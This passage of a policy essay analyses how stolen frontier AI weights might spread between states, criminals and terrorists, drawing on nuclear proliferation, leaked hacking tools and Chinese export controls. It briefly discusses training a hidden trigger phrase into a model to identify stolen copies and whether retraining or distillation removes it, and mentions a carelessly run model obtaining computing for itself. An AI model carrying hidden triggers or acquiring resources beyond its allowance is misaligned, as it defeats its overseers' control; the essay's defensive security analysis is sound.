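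The danger of domestic tyranny grows with the number of states that hold the model, even as the danger of one country dominating the others falls. Each government that steals the model gains a new way to watch its citizens and to replace officials or soldiers who might refuse orders. If ten governments have it, rulers in ten countries could use it to make themselves impossible to remove.

For this danger, a state thief matters far more than a non-state one. It could check a foreign government's power while increasing its own power at home. An insider with a stolen copy but no data centre could do neither. The people best placed to seize power may be the developer's leaders and its own government, because they already have access to both the model and the computing needed to run it.

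### The five dangers compared

The table sorts the dangers by what each mainly depends on. The amounts of computing are rough and would fall if models became more efficient.

| Danger | What it mainly depends on | Computing needed | Thief of greater concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty misuse | The number of holders, because each might be willing to kill on a large scale | Little: perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to extract knowledge | Non-state, especially competent and well-funded groups; states with weapons programmes also matter |
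| Losing control of a carelessly run copy | The worst holder among those with large data centres, and how many of them there are | Large, unless the model can obtain more for itself | State |
| A race that squeezes out safety work | The strongest rival and how close it is to the leader | Very large: enough to train the next model | State, or a rival AI company |
| Failure to agree on a slowdown | The number of holders able to continue frontier development, and trust between the strongest | Very large | State |
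| Seizure of power by a sole holder | Whether a strong rival has the model; within countries, the number of governments that have it | Very large | State, though its copy may also limit a foreign holder's power |

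## Whether a state would pass a stolen model on

Keeping criminals and weaker states out of a developer's systems achieves less if they can get the same model from a government that stole it. In the earlier invented example, three powerful states each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and shutting out twelve weaker thieves lowered the total risk by 43 percentage points. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the three states gives the model to all twelve, the expected benefit falls to 39 points. If that chance is 50 per cent, the benefit falls to about 22 points. Partial protection loses value in proportion to the chance of onward transfer, meaning a holder's deliberate sale, gift or publication of the weights.

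Nobody has publicly shown that a government stole a frontier model, so there are no direct cases to study. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which several states have helped others build, and from how the Chinese government treats the strongest models its own companies make.

### What a thief would gain by sharing

Criminals could make money by selling copies. Activists who believe AI should be open to everybody would publish the weights, a possibility Banerjee raises. Terrorists would be more likely to keep their copy for their own use, since offering it to others would draw attention to them. Publication is the worst of these outcomes for everyone else, because a single activist group could make the weights available to anyone, even if no other holder passed its copy on.

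A state has more to lose by sharing. If it stole the model to catch up with the United States, each copy it gives away helps another country catch up with it, and the recipient may one day use the copy against it. A transfer could also expose the theft. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen American model because being identified as the thief would harm them diplomatically. The developer would also tighten its security if it learned of the theft, so a state that hopes to steal the next model should want to keep this one secret.

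He takes private sale more seriously, and guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more. But he doubts that the weights would be worth that much. Openly available models may be only a couple of months behind, a buyer without huge data centres could not undercut the developer's own service, and a buyer could learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model. He also assumes that the only buyers would be countries in the race to AGI, which are the seller's own competitors. An unreleased model would sell for more, especially if it could speed up AI research, but the thief would also gain more by keeping it secret.

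Another problem for the seller is that the buyer can copy the model just as cheaply. After one sale there are two possible sellers, and competition between them would push the price down. A state that wants money would therefore have to earn most of it from the first sale, or find buyers with their own reasons to keep the model to themselves.

A state could also help an ally without handing over the weights, by running the model on its own computers and answering the ally's requests, as developers do for paying customers. It could then cut the ally off if they fell out. The ally would need the weights only if it wanted to adapt the model, hide what it was asking or protect itself against being cut off. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a promise of military protection, which gives an ally some of the benefit of a weapon it does not control. The option of sharing only the model's answers should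 make transfers of weights between states less common, though those answers could be enough for a terrorist group.

### Whether the developer would recognise its own model

Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a hidden trigger into its model, so that a secret phrase produces a telltale response and the model otherwise behaves normally. If a suspicious model appeared, the developer could enter the phrase and check for that response. This would work on a published model or a public service, but not on a copy that one intelligence agency had quietly given to another, because the developer could not send it any requests.

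Further training might remove the trigger. Most thieves would retrain the model at least lightly, to strip out its safeguards. A thief who does not know the phrase cannot train the model specifically to ignore it, so light retraining on other subjects could well leave the trigger in place. Heavier retraining might erase it by accident. A careful thief could also distil the stolen model, training a new one on its answers to ordinary questions. Those answers would not contain the telltale response, so the new model would probably never learn it.

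The developer could estimate beforehand how likely a trigger is to survive by retraining copies of its own model in the ways a thief might. It could also plant several triggers. If each of ten had an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving, at least one would survive 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, since the same retraining would act on all ten. If a thief published the weights after only light retraining, the developer would hardly need a trigger, because the weights would be nearly the same as its own.

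A larger weakness is that every stolen copy has the same trigger, so it can identify the model but not the thief. If China and Russia had both stolen a model that later turned up in Iran, investigators would have to use other means to find out which of them had supplied it, as they do after terrorist attacks.

### Why a state would not give terrorists the bomb

*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines the fear that a hostile state might secretly give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon. The American government had used this fear to help justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Lieber and Press argue that giving terrorists the weapon makes sense only if the state expects to remain anonymous, since a leader who did not mind retaliation could simply attack directly.

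No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press looked at how often investigators identify the culprits in ordinary terrorism. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, puts the rate at 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks. The rate was much higher for attacks on the territory of the United States or a major ally, where investigators solved 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people (Lieber and Press, 2013, *The Sham of All Fears*).

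These figures are for identifying the terrorist group. Lieber and Press relied on reasoning to link the group to its sponsor. They argued that a state would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two state sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators would therefore find the sponsor through its long relationship with the group. They would not have to rely on the bomb's chemistry, since intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies have solved most past cases.

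One reader of their post asked whether a government could escape punishment by blaming a rogue faction, as Pakistan might blame its intelligence service. Press replied that if an adviser proposed this to Iran's supreme leader, the adviser would be hanged, because the plan relies on Israel and America being merciful once they trace the bomb. He accepted that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed, but that would not be a deliberate transfer.

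The reasoning is persuasive, but the historical evidence for it is weaker than the 97 per cent figure suggests. If only one sponsor of terrorism has had nuclear weapons, hardly any government has ever had to choose whether to pass them on, so the absence of transfers is weak evidence of restraint. The argument depends mostly on the threat of retaliation.

That threat can be put into a simple inequality. Let *b* be what a state gains from a transfer, *a* the chance that the victim traces the attack to it, and *c* the cost of the punishment that follows. The transfer pays only if

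*b* > *ac*.

For a nuclear attack, *c* is probably the end of the regime. If that is a hundred times as bad for the state as the gain is good, the state can expect to benefit from the transfer only when the chance of being traced is below 1 per cent. If the punishment for passing on an AI model is instead a round of sanctions twice as bad as the gain is good, the state can expect to benefit whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. Victims would presumably retaliate hard against a state that had passed on a model that helped terrorists kill thousands of people, but perhaps not if the recipients had used it for fraud or propaganda. The nuclear argument is therefore most reassuring about mass-casualty attacks, which are also the main reason to worry about terrorists having a frontier model.

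### When states have helped others get the bomb

States have been less careful about transfers to one another. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, assembled data on what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. According to Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, the term covers a state's transfer of bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making such material, and his cases ran from 1951 to 2000. He found that the supplier's strategic position best predicted whether it would help. The data did not support the usual explanation, economic motives.

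His explanation is that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. He counts a state as strong, relative to a particular country, if it could invade that country. Once the country has the bomb, the strong state can no longer safely invade it or threaten to, and may be drawn into its crises. A state that was already too weak to invade the country loses no such freedom, and it benefits if the country's bomb constrains one of its stronger enemies.

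Kroenig's 2010 remarks, also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, gave three conditions that make nuclear assistance more likely: the supplier is weak relative to the recipient, the two share an enemy, and the supplier does not rely on a superpower for security. France met all of them reasonably well when it helped Israel between 1959 and 1965. It was fighting in Algeria and saw an Israeli bomb as a check on Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The United States refused Israel's requests and tried to stop the French because it feared a regional war could draw in both superpowers.

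On this reasoning, a state with a stolen model would be most willing to share it with a country that it could not coerce anyway and that opposes the same rival. China would be more willing to give a copy to Russia than to a weaker neighbour with which it has a territorial dispute. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because a bomb mainly protects its owner, while a model might help its new owner overtake the supplier. A recipient with few chips would be unlikely to do that, so the supplier may consider a recipient's computing power as important as its military strength.

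### The Khan network

The best-documented case of onward transfer began with a theft from a company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to Urenco's more advanced German designs, which he was supposed to translate. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) recounts that he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan's prime minister soon gave him control of the country's enrichment programme. Dutch authorities considered arresting him, but American intelligence officers twice persuaded them to keep watching him instead.

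By the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services thought he was working only for Pakistan and apparently missed that he had started exporting. His network sold centrifuge parts to Iran from the late 1980s and to Libya from 1997, and probably supplied North Korea too. An Iraqi memo suggests that he also offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but Iraq seems to have suspected a trap. Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. In late 2001 or early 2002 it also received plans for a nuclear weapon, apparently with Chinese notes in the margins. Khan had acquired the blueprints of a Chinese bomb about twenty years earlier, so Libya may have been the third country to hold that design.

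How far Pakistan's government was involved remains disputed. In his confession of February 2004, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Khan said that no government official had ever authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later claimed that senior generals had directed the transfers to Iran and North Korea, and that one of them had accepted a $3 million bribe from North Korea. Kroenig also thinks that the state supported Khan. He argues that Pakistan was estranged from Washington at the time and wanted to create trouble for it by arming its enemies. Laufer notes that military staff travelled with Khan to North Korea, which suggests that the government might have known, though Musharraf denied it.

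Neither version is reassuring. If Pakistan's leaders approved Khan's sales, they behaved as Kroenig's theory predicts. If they did not, a trusted official sold the country's most sensitive technology for well over a decade before anybody stopped him. Kroenig's finding that money does not drive governments does not cover the officials who work for them, and a government that steals a model must give somebody access to the copy. Losses the thief does not intend are a separate problem, and may be the larger one. But every known or suspected customer in Laufer's chronology was a state, and Khan is not known to have dealt with terrorists.

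States have given nuclear help to allies and the enemies of their enemies, sometimes recklessly, but no state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon.

### How a file differs from a bomb

Khan's blueprints resemble model weights more closely than a finished bomb does, because he could sell them and still keep a copy. But Libya could not build a bomb from blueprints alone. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, about a million pieces, and a factory in Malaysia had to make many of them. In October 2003 authorities stopped a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. A model's weights would fit on a few hard drives or could be sent over an encrypted connection, so authorities would have no shipload of parts to intercept. The recipient would need only a modest number of chips to extract dangerous knowledge from the model.

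A stolen model may also be harder to trace than a nuclear weapon once someone uses it. A nuclear explosion leaves material that investigators can compare with known sources, and there would be very few possible suppliers. A biological attack would not reveal whether a model had advised the attackers, or which one. The possible suppliers might include every holder of a stolen copy, and the attackers could have used an openly available model instead, so a guilty state could plausibly deny involvement. Lieber and Press would reply that most tracing has depended on informers and intercepted messages, not forensic evidence. That remains true, so keeping a transfer secret would still depend on everybody involved keeping quiet.

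Models also go out of date much faster than bombs. A 1966 bomb design was apparently still worth buying in 2001. A state that stole a model would be more willing to share it after a year, because it should have something better by then and would give up little of its own advantage. The old model would be of little use to a country trying to reach superintelligence first, but if it could help with a biological weapon when it was new, it still could a year later.

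Because copying is so cheap, each recipient can become a supplier. Suppose that each holder passes the model to *r* others on average, and that the recipients behave in the same way. If *n* parties steal the model, the expected number that end up with it is

*n* / (1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is below 1. With three thieves and *r* at 0.4, five parties end up with the model. At 0.8 it is fifteen, and at 1 or above the model keeps spreading until nobody else wants it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, which suggests a low value of *r*, but the difficulty of making a bomb kept that number down as well as the reluctance of suppliers. With weights, only the reluctance would remain. A developer that has reduced the number of thieves to three should therefore care a great deal about which three they are.

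### China, Russia, North Korea and Iran

China is the thief best able to build on a stolen model, so it would gain most from keeping the model to itself. Kroenig argued in 2010 that China and Russia worried less than the United States about a nuclear-armed Iran because they were middle powers, and that they might welcome the constraint Iran would place on America. China is much stronger now, so by his reasoning it should have become more cautious about spreading powerful technology. If it did want to help Russia or another partner, it could offer the model as a service and keep the weights.

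Russia could do less with a stolen model, and Banerjee uses it as his example of a country without the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI. A thief in that position has less to lose by trading its copy, perhaps to China for chips or money. Western governments have also long accused Russia of sheltering criminal hackers who attack foreign targets. Russia might let these groups use a model for hacking, although a government that depends on criminals obeying it has a reason to keep the weights from them.

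North Korea seems the most likely seller. Its hackers already steal money for the state, and it has bartered missile technology for outside help. Banerjee's $100 million would cover between an eighth and a quarter of the country's yearly spending on cyber operations, by the estimates RAND cited. Kroenig's work is a reason to be less confident. He mentions North Korea as the standard example of the view that poor countries sell nuclear technology for cash, which he considers essentially wrong. But his doubts about the money motive may apply less to models, because a bomb helps a foreign government resist stronger powers for decades, while selling a model that will soon be out of date is closer to ordinary commerce.

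The worry about Iran is different because it sponsors armed groups such as Hezbollah. Iran already gives these groups weapons and training, and it might also give them a model to help with propaganda, planning or hacking. Helping a group develop a biological weapon would be far more dangerous for Iran, because its sponsorship is well known and its enemies would suspect it immediately.

These differences strengthen the case for RAND's fourth security level (SL4). If SL4 kept out North Korea and Iran but not China, the country still able to steal the model would be the one with the most reason to keep it to itself. However, RAND does not say which grade of attack each country can mount, and North Korea's hackers are good enough that a developer should not assume SL4 would stop them.

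### Why China's open models are a weak precedent

One objection is that Chinese companies already give away their best models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which within a day led a well-known ranking for one kind of programming. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that on 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". If the Chinese state welcomes its companies publishing models this strong, it might seem unlikely to keep a stolen one to itself.

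Publishing one's own model brings benefits that publishing a stolen one would not. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that openness has won Chinese developers trust, customers and recognition abroad, at some cost in revenue. It has also brought China influence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japanese and Singaporean developers have built national models on Chinese ones, and that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that July. A stolen American model, if published, would compete with Chinese companies' products and embarrass the government.

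The Chinese government has also become more cautious about its companies' strongest models. The Ministry of Commerce spent a month in the summer of 2026 discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, which relays a Reuters story. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that the talks covered both closed and open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

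On 16 October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a model's weights or source code if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached the training threshold, and estimated that the largest training run was about a fifth of it. Four released Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold.

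The draft treats a model that meets these tests differently depending on how it reaches foreigners.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or online connection to the provider's computers | No licence needed |
| As a copy on the Chinese provider's own cloud computers abroad | Licence needed, but possibly automatic |
| As a copy on another company's computers abroad | Licence needed |
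| By downloading weights that the company newly publishes | Licence needed, but automatic or similarly quick |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |

MOFCOM explained the draft in an official question-and-answer statement, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of the technologies, such as AI that writes and disguises malicious code, to endanger national security and humanity's common security. The draft would ban exports of that technology outright. MOFCOM also promised extra help with technology exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. This combination resembles the nuclear pattern of withholding dangerous technology from non-state groups while helping friendly governments. But MOFCOM's public reasons may not be its actual motives, and ChinaTalk thinks the controls on the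 strongest general models have more to do with protecting intellectual property.

The draft would still allow open release. The ministry says it would clear open-source releases almost as soon as companies file for them, but *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thought it unclear what this would mean in practice. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply without actually doing so. The public could comment until 15 November, and exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

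Some companies have become more careful before a final rule. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. Alibaba's decision may have had little to do with the government, since Transpacifica notes that the company had already withheld an earlier top model, apparently for business reasons.

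China's policy thus gives little reason to expect it to publish a stolen American model. A model worth stealing would probably be stronger than any Chinese one, and Beijing most wants to control the export of the strongest models. The greater danger is that some of the stolen model's abilities would spread through a Chinese company's own releases. The state could let a company distil the stolen model into its next product and publish that product under the company's name. A hidden trigger would probably not survive distillation, and the American developer might think the company had merely collected answers through ordinary accounts, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Under the October draft, officials could stop such a release, but they could also approve it automatically.

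## Whether a state could keep a stolen model from leaking

A government that wants to keep a stolen model to itself may still lose control of it. An employee could sell a copy, another country's hackers could break in, or a contractor could leave the file on a badly protected server. Such leaks would undo partial protection as thoroughly as a deliberate sale or gift would.

The closest evidence we have is how well states have kept their own hacking tools secret. Like model weights, a hacking tool is a file that anyone can copy, and it is most useful to an intelligence agency while nobody else has it. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), American officials consider such tools essential to national defence, although tools the government develops may escape its control. Several have escaped, including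 some from the world's most capable agencies.

### The tools the NSA lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing samples of hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a hacking team that researchers link to the NSA. The releases continued for months and ended with a large batch in April 2017, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

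CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team for the EU's institutions, dates the main release to 14 April. The next month, attackers used one of the tools, EternalBlue, to spread WannaCry, which locked people's computers and demanded a ransom. iVerify (2026), a phone security company, says that attackers used EternalBlue again in the NotPetya attacks six weeks after WannaCry, and later that year in software for robbing bank accounts. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya in the billions of dollars.

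The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The leak therefore helped other states as well as criminals. If a stronger state steals a frontier model, its copy could likewise reach countries such as North Korea, even if the developer's own security keeps them out.

At least one other party had some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye, a Chinese hacking group, had used a variant of one of these tools on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the main release. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*, researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

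Symantec did not know how Buckeye got the tools. The explanation that best fitted the evidence was that Buckeye had observed an Equation Group attack and built its own version from the network traffic. Buckeye's variant differed from the published one, and Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had found a poorly secured server or that an insider had leaked the tools.

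Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and the United States charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using its tools until at least September 2018, so either the group had kept working or it had passed them to another group. The tools may therefore have changed hands twice in secret, and Symantec reported the first transfer only about three years after it happened. Other states may have lost tools without outsiders ever finding out, and the same could happen with a stolen model.

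### Insiders and contractors

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak in 2022. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden partly released in 2020, found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. The review estimated that the employee behind the leak had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It added that if the data had gone secretly to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known of the loss.

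An agency that is good at breaking into other people's systems is evidently not always good at protecting its own. RAND's grades of attack are therefore little help in predicting which thieves would keep a stolen model secure. A state able to mount an OC5 operation could store the model on a system that lets an ordinary employee copy it.

The best-documented recent case involves a private contractor, L3Harris Trenchant. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, is an Australian who had once worked for his own country's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years that the firm was supposed to sell only to the American government and select allies.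 Exploits are code that takes advantage of software flaws. He sold the components to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under written contracts that also paid him for continuing support. A judge sentenced him in February 2026.

Williams estimated that his employer lost $35 million, so he sold the tools for a small fraction of their value to their owner. Banerjee's guess of $100 million for a stolen model is 25 times the most Williams could have made. If someone with access to a state's stolen copy could sell it for even a tenth of that price, they would face a greater temptation than Williams did.

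Hansen quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker, known as Operation Zero, resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The Treasury also sanctioned an associate it suspects of belonging to Trickbot, a criminal hacking group. This suggests that the market supplying governments is close to the one supplying criminals, though it doesn't show that Trickbot got the tools.

China has similar problems with its contractors. In February 2024 somebody posted internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police and intelligence services, publicly on GitHub, including contracts, chat messages and product descriptions. American prosecutors alleged the following year that i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to Chinese government offices. A contractor that stole a frontier model this way would have a copy before any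 government did, and might keep that copy after selling the state another.

### Phone exploits that reached criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a set of iPhone exploits, also called Coruna, that passed from government-style spying to ordinary crime within a year. A surveillance company's customer was using the exploits in February 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used them against selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group in China had put them on many fake financial websites, where they attacked visitors' iPhones regardless of location and tried to steal cryptocurrency.

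It is uncertain who built Coruna. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says a state almost certainly built it, "very likely the United States", and then lost it to a leak or theft. iVerify had examined the code, but it also sells protection against such attacks. Google does not name a builder and says it does not know how the exploits spread, though it suspects an active market in second-hand ones. Nextgov/FCW discusses the possible American origin alongside the Williams case, but that is not evidence that Williams sold Coruna. It is safer to treat Coruna as evidence that expensive spying tools reach criminals than as proof of another American leak.

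DarkSword, a similar set of exploits, spread even further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) says that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. These users included the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. Google published its findings on 18 March 2026, and six days later Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) reported that DarkSword had appeared on GitHub. CyberScoop reported that some security specialists feared mass attacks, while others were confident in Apple's defences.

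Attackers used Coruna less selectively as it spread. The suspected Russian group used it only on chosen people in one area, while the criminals used it on anyone they could attract to their websites. Something similar might happen with a stolen model. The state that stole it would have particular uses in mind and something to lose if they went wrong, but later holders might have neither.

### How guarding a model differs

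These cases do not show how often states lose their secrets. The United States lost important tools from the NSA, the CIA and a contractor within about a decade, but it must have kept many others, and outsiders do not know how many. The losses that people hear about are the most spectacular ones, but the Buckeye case shows that quieter losses can go unnoticed for years. The cases support the view that a leak is a serious possibility for any state, but they do not show whether the chance for a given secret is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

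A state could keep a stolen model safer than a hacking tool, mainly because it could run the model entirely in its own data centre. A hacking tool has to reach its target, where the victim or a security company may capture it. Google recovered all of Coruna because the criminals were using it on public websites, and in one case they had deployed a version that revealed the exploits' internal names. Even if a stolen model helped with hacking, the victims would see the attack but would not receive the weights, so the route that Symantec thought most likely for Buckeye would not work.

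The size of the weights gives weaker protection. Dean thinks the main difficulty for a developer trying to reach the third level of security for weights is restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres. But a thief could send out his two-terabyte file in two months at an average of about 3 megabits per second, which is less than many home connections can carry. A state that watched its own network closely might notice this. An employee could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, and the CIA's upper estimate of the data taken in the Vault 7 leak is 17 times the size of Dean's file.

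Whether a stolen model leaks probably depends more on how many people have access to the weights than on the size of the file. Most of a state's analysts could send questions to the model without being able to copy it, but researchers who want to retrain it or study how it works often need the weights. A state that wants to build a better model from the stolen one would therefore find it harder to restrict access than a state that only wants answers.

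Dean's forecast offers a rough way to think about the effect. He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to a leading American company's research secrets were leaking them to the other side, a rate he called roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. Suppose that each person able to copy a state's stolen weights has the same chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With *m* such people, the chance that at least one does is

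1 − 0.995ᵐ,

or about 10 per cent for twenty people and 39 per cent for a hundred. The real rate could be much lower. Spies pass secrets to a particular government and do not usually sell them to criminals, and a state may screen and watch its employees more closely than a company does. If the chance per person were a tenth as high, a hundred people would carry a risk of about 5 per cent.

The Meta and Mistral models both leaked after their developers shared them, Meta with outside researchers and Mistral with an early customer. The head of Mistral blamed an employee of that customer. Both models were much smaller than a stolen frontier model would be, and neither was as valuable or as secret. The leaks still show that a developer's security cannot protect a copy held by someone else.

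A state with its own AI programme would have strong reasons to guard its copy. Dean predicts that China would adopt the third security level for weights in 2026 for fear of American sabotage. After stealing a leading model, China would watch its staff closely and divide them into separate groups. It would reach the fifth level a few months before the United States, partly because its programme would be in one development zone, while American data centres are spread out. The forecast is part of a fictional scenario, but the motive is plausible. A state without a large programme would have less to protect from sabotage, so it might guard its copy less carefully.

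Even in Dean's account, the stolen weights would at first be held at a security level below SL5. If the developer is at SL4 and the thief is at SL3, any state capable of an ordinary OC4 operation could steal the model from the thief, though not from the developer. That state would first have to learn that the thief had the model. Secrecy would make this harder, but intelligence agencies spy on one another, and some could well find out.

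A leaked model could also do harm for longer than a leaked exploit, because nobody could send out a fix that stopped it from explaining how to make a biological weapon. Microsoft had issued a fix before the main Shadow Brokers release, so WannaCry succeeded on computers whose owners had not installed it. Apple had fixed the flaws behind DarkSword by the time it was public, and Coruna does not work on the latest version of the iPhone's software, though criminals still found enough old phones to make Coruna worth using.

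### What leaks do to the total danger

The invented example of three states and twelve weaker thieves shows why the number of state thieves would matter more if states leak. Each state has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the twelve, here all non-state groups, has a 5 per cent chance. The developer shuts out the twelve, but a leak from any state gives the model to all of them. If *λ* is each state's chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* states does is

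*L* = 1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ.

The twelve together have a 46 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if they get the model, so the chance that they cause one by way of a leak is 0.46*L*. To avoid catastrophe altogether, the states must not cause one either, so the total chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ(1 − 0.46*L*).

If three states each have a 10 per cent chance of leaking the model, *L* is about 27 per cent and the total is about 18 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent if states never leaked. With only one state, *L* is 10 per cent and the total is 6.5 per cent. Keeping out two of the three states therefore lowers the danger by about 11 percentage points, although their own conduct would have added only about 4 points.

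| Each state's chance of a leak | Total with three states | Total with one state | Reduction from keeping out two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 2.0% | 4 points |
| 1% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 5 points |
| 5% | 12% | 4.3% | 8 points |
| 10% | 18% | 6.5% | 11 points |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Certain | 49% | 47% | 2 points |

As the leak rate falls, the reduction shrinks towards the 4 points that the states alone account for. At a leak rate of 1 per cent, leaks hardly affect the argument. The reduction is also small when leaks are certain, because the model then reaches everybody if even one state steals it. Limiting the number of state thieves is most valuable when each state is fairly likely to keep the model from leaking but several states are unlikely to all do so.

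The figures in the table are for a leak that gives all twelve groups the model at once, as publication on GitHub might. A private sale would do less damage at first. If each leak reached only one group, and a different one each time, a 10 per cent leak rate would give a total of 7.3 per cent with three states and 2.5 per cent with one, a difference of about 5 points. Preventing publication is therefore much more important than preventing a private sale, although a private buyer might publish the model later, as the Shadow Brokers did with their tools after trying to auction them.

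Leaks also affect how much a developer gains from each level of security. Suppose SL3 shuts out the twelve groups but leaves twenty states able to steal the model, and SL4 reduces the twenty to three. Suppose also that every state able to steal the model does so, and that each again has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself.

| Each state's chance of a leak | Twenty states and twelve groups can steal it | SL3: twenty states can | SL4: three states can |
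|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 64% | 39% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 60% | 18% |

At a 10 per cent leak rate, SL3 lowers the total by only about 4 points, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of twenty states loses the model to the groups SL3 was supposed to stop. SL4 then lowers it by another 42 points. At a 1 per cent leak rate, SL3 alone lowers the total considerably. Fewer than twenty states would probably steal the model, and those that did might differ widely in how well they guarded it. Still, a developer that relies on SL3 to keep its model from terrorists also relies on the security of every state that can defeat SL3.

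## How long theft protection keeps others from the same capability

A group that cannot steal a frontier model may only have to wait for an equally capable one. Some companies publish the weights of models that are a few months behind the best. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, and spies can steal the methods used to make it. AI tools may also make the group better at stealing. If the wait is short, theft protection achieves less than might be expected from the number of groups it stops.

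In the earlier invented example, shutting out twelve weaker thieves lowered the chance of catastrophe from 49.1 to 5.9 per cent, assuming they never got an equally dangerous model another way. Suppose those chances cover one year and are spread evenly over it, and that such a model is released openly after four months. The twelve then have eight months to misuse it, and the chance of catastrophe over the year is 37.6 per cent. Protection would lower the chance by about 12 percentage points instead of 43.

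### Open models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model. In May 2026 it found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months.

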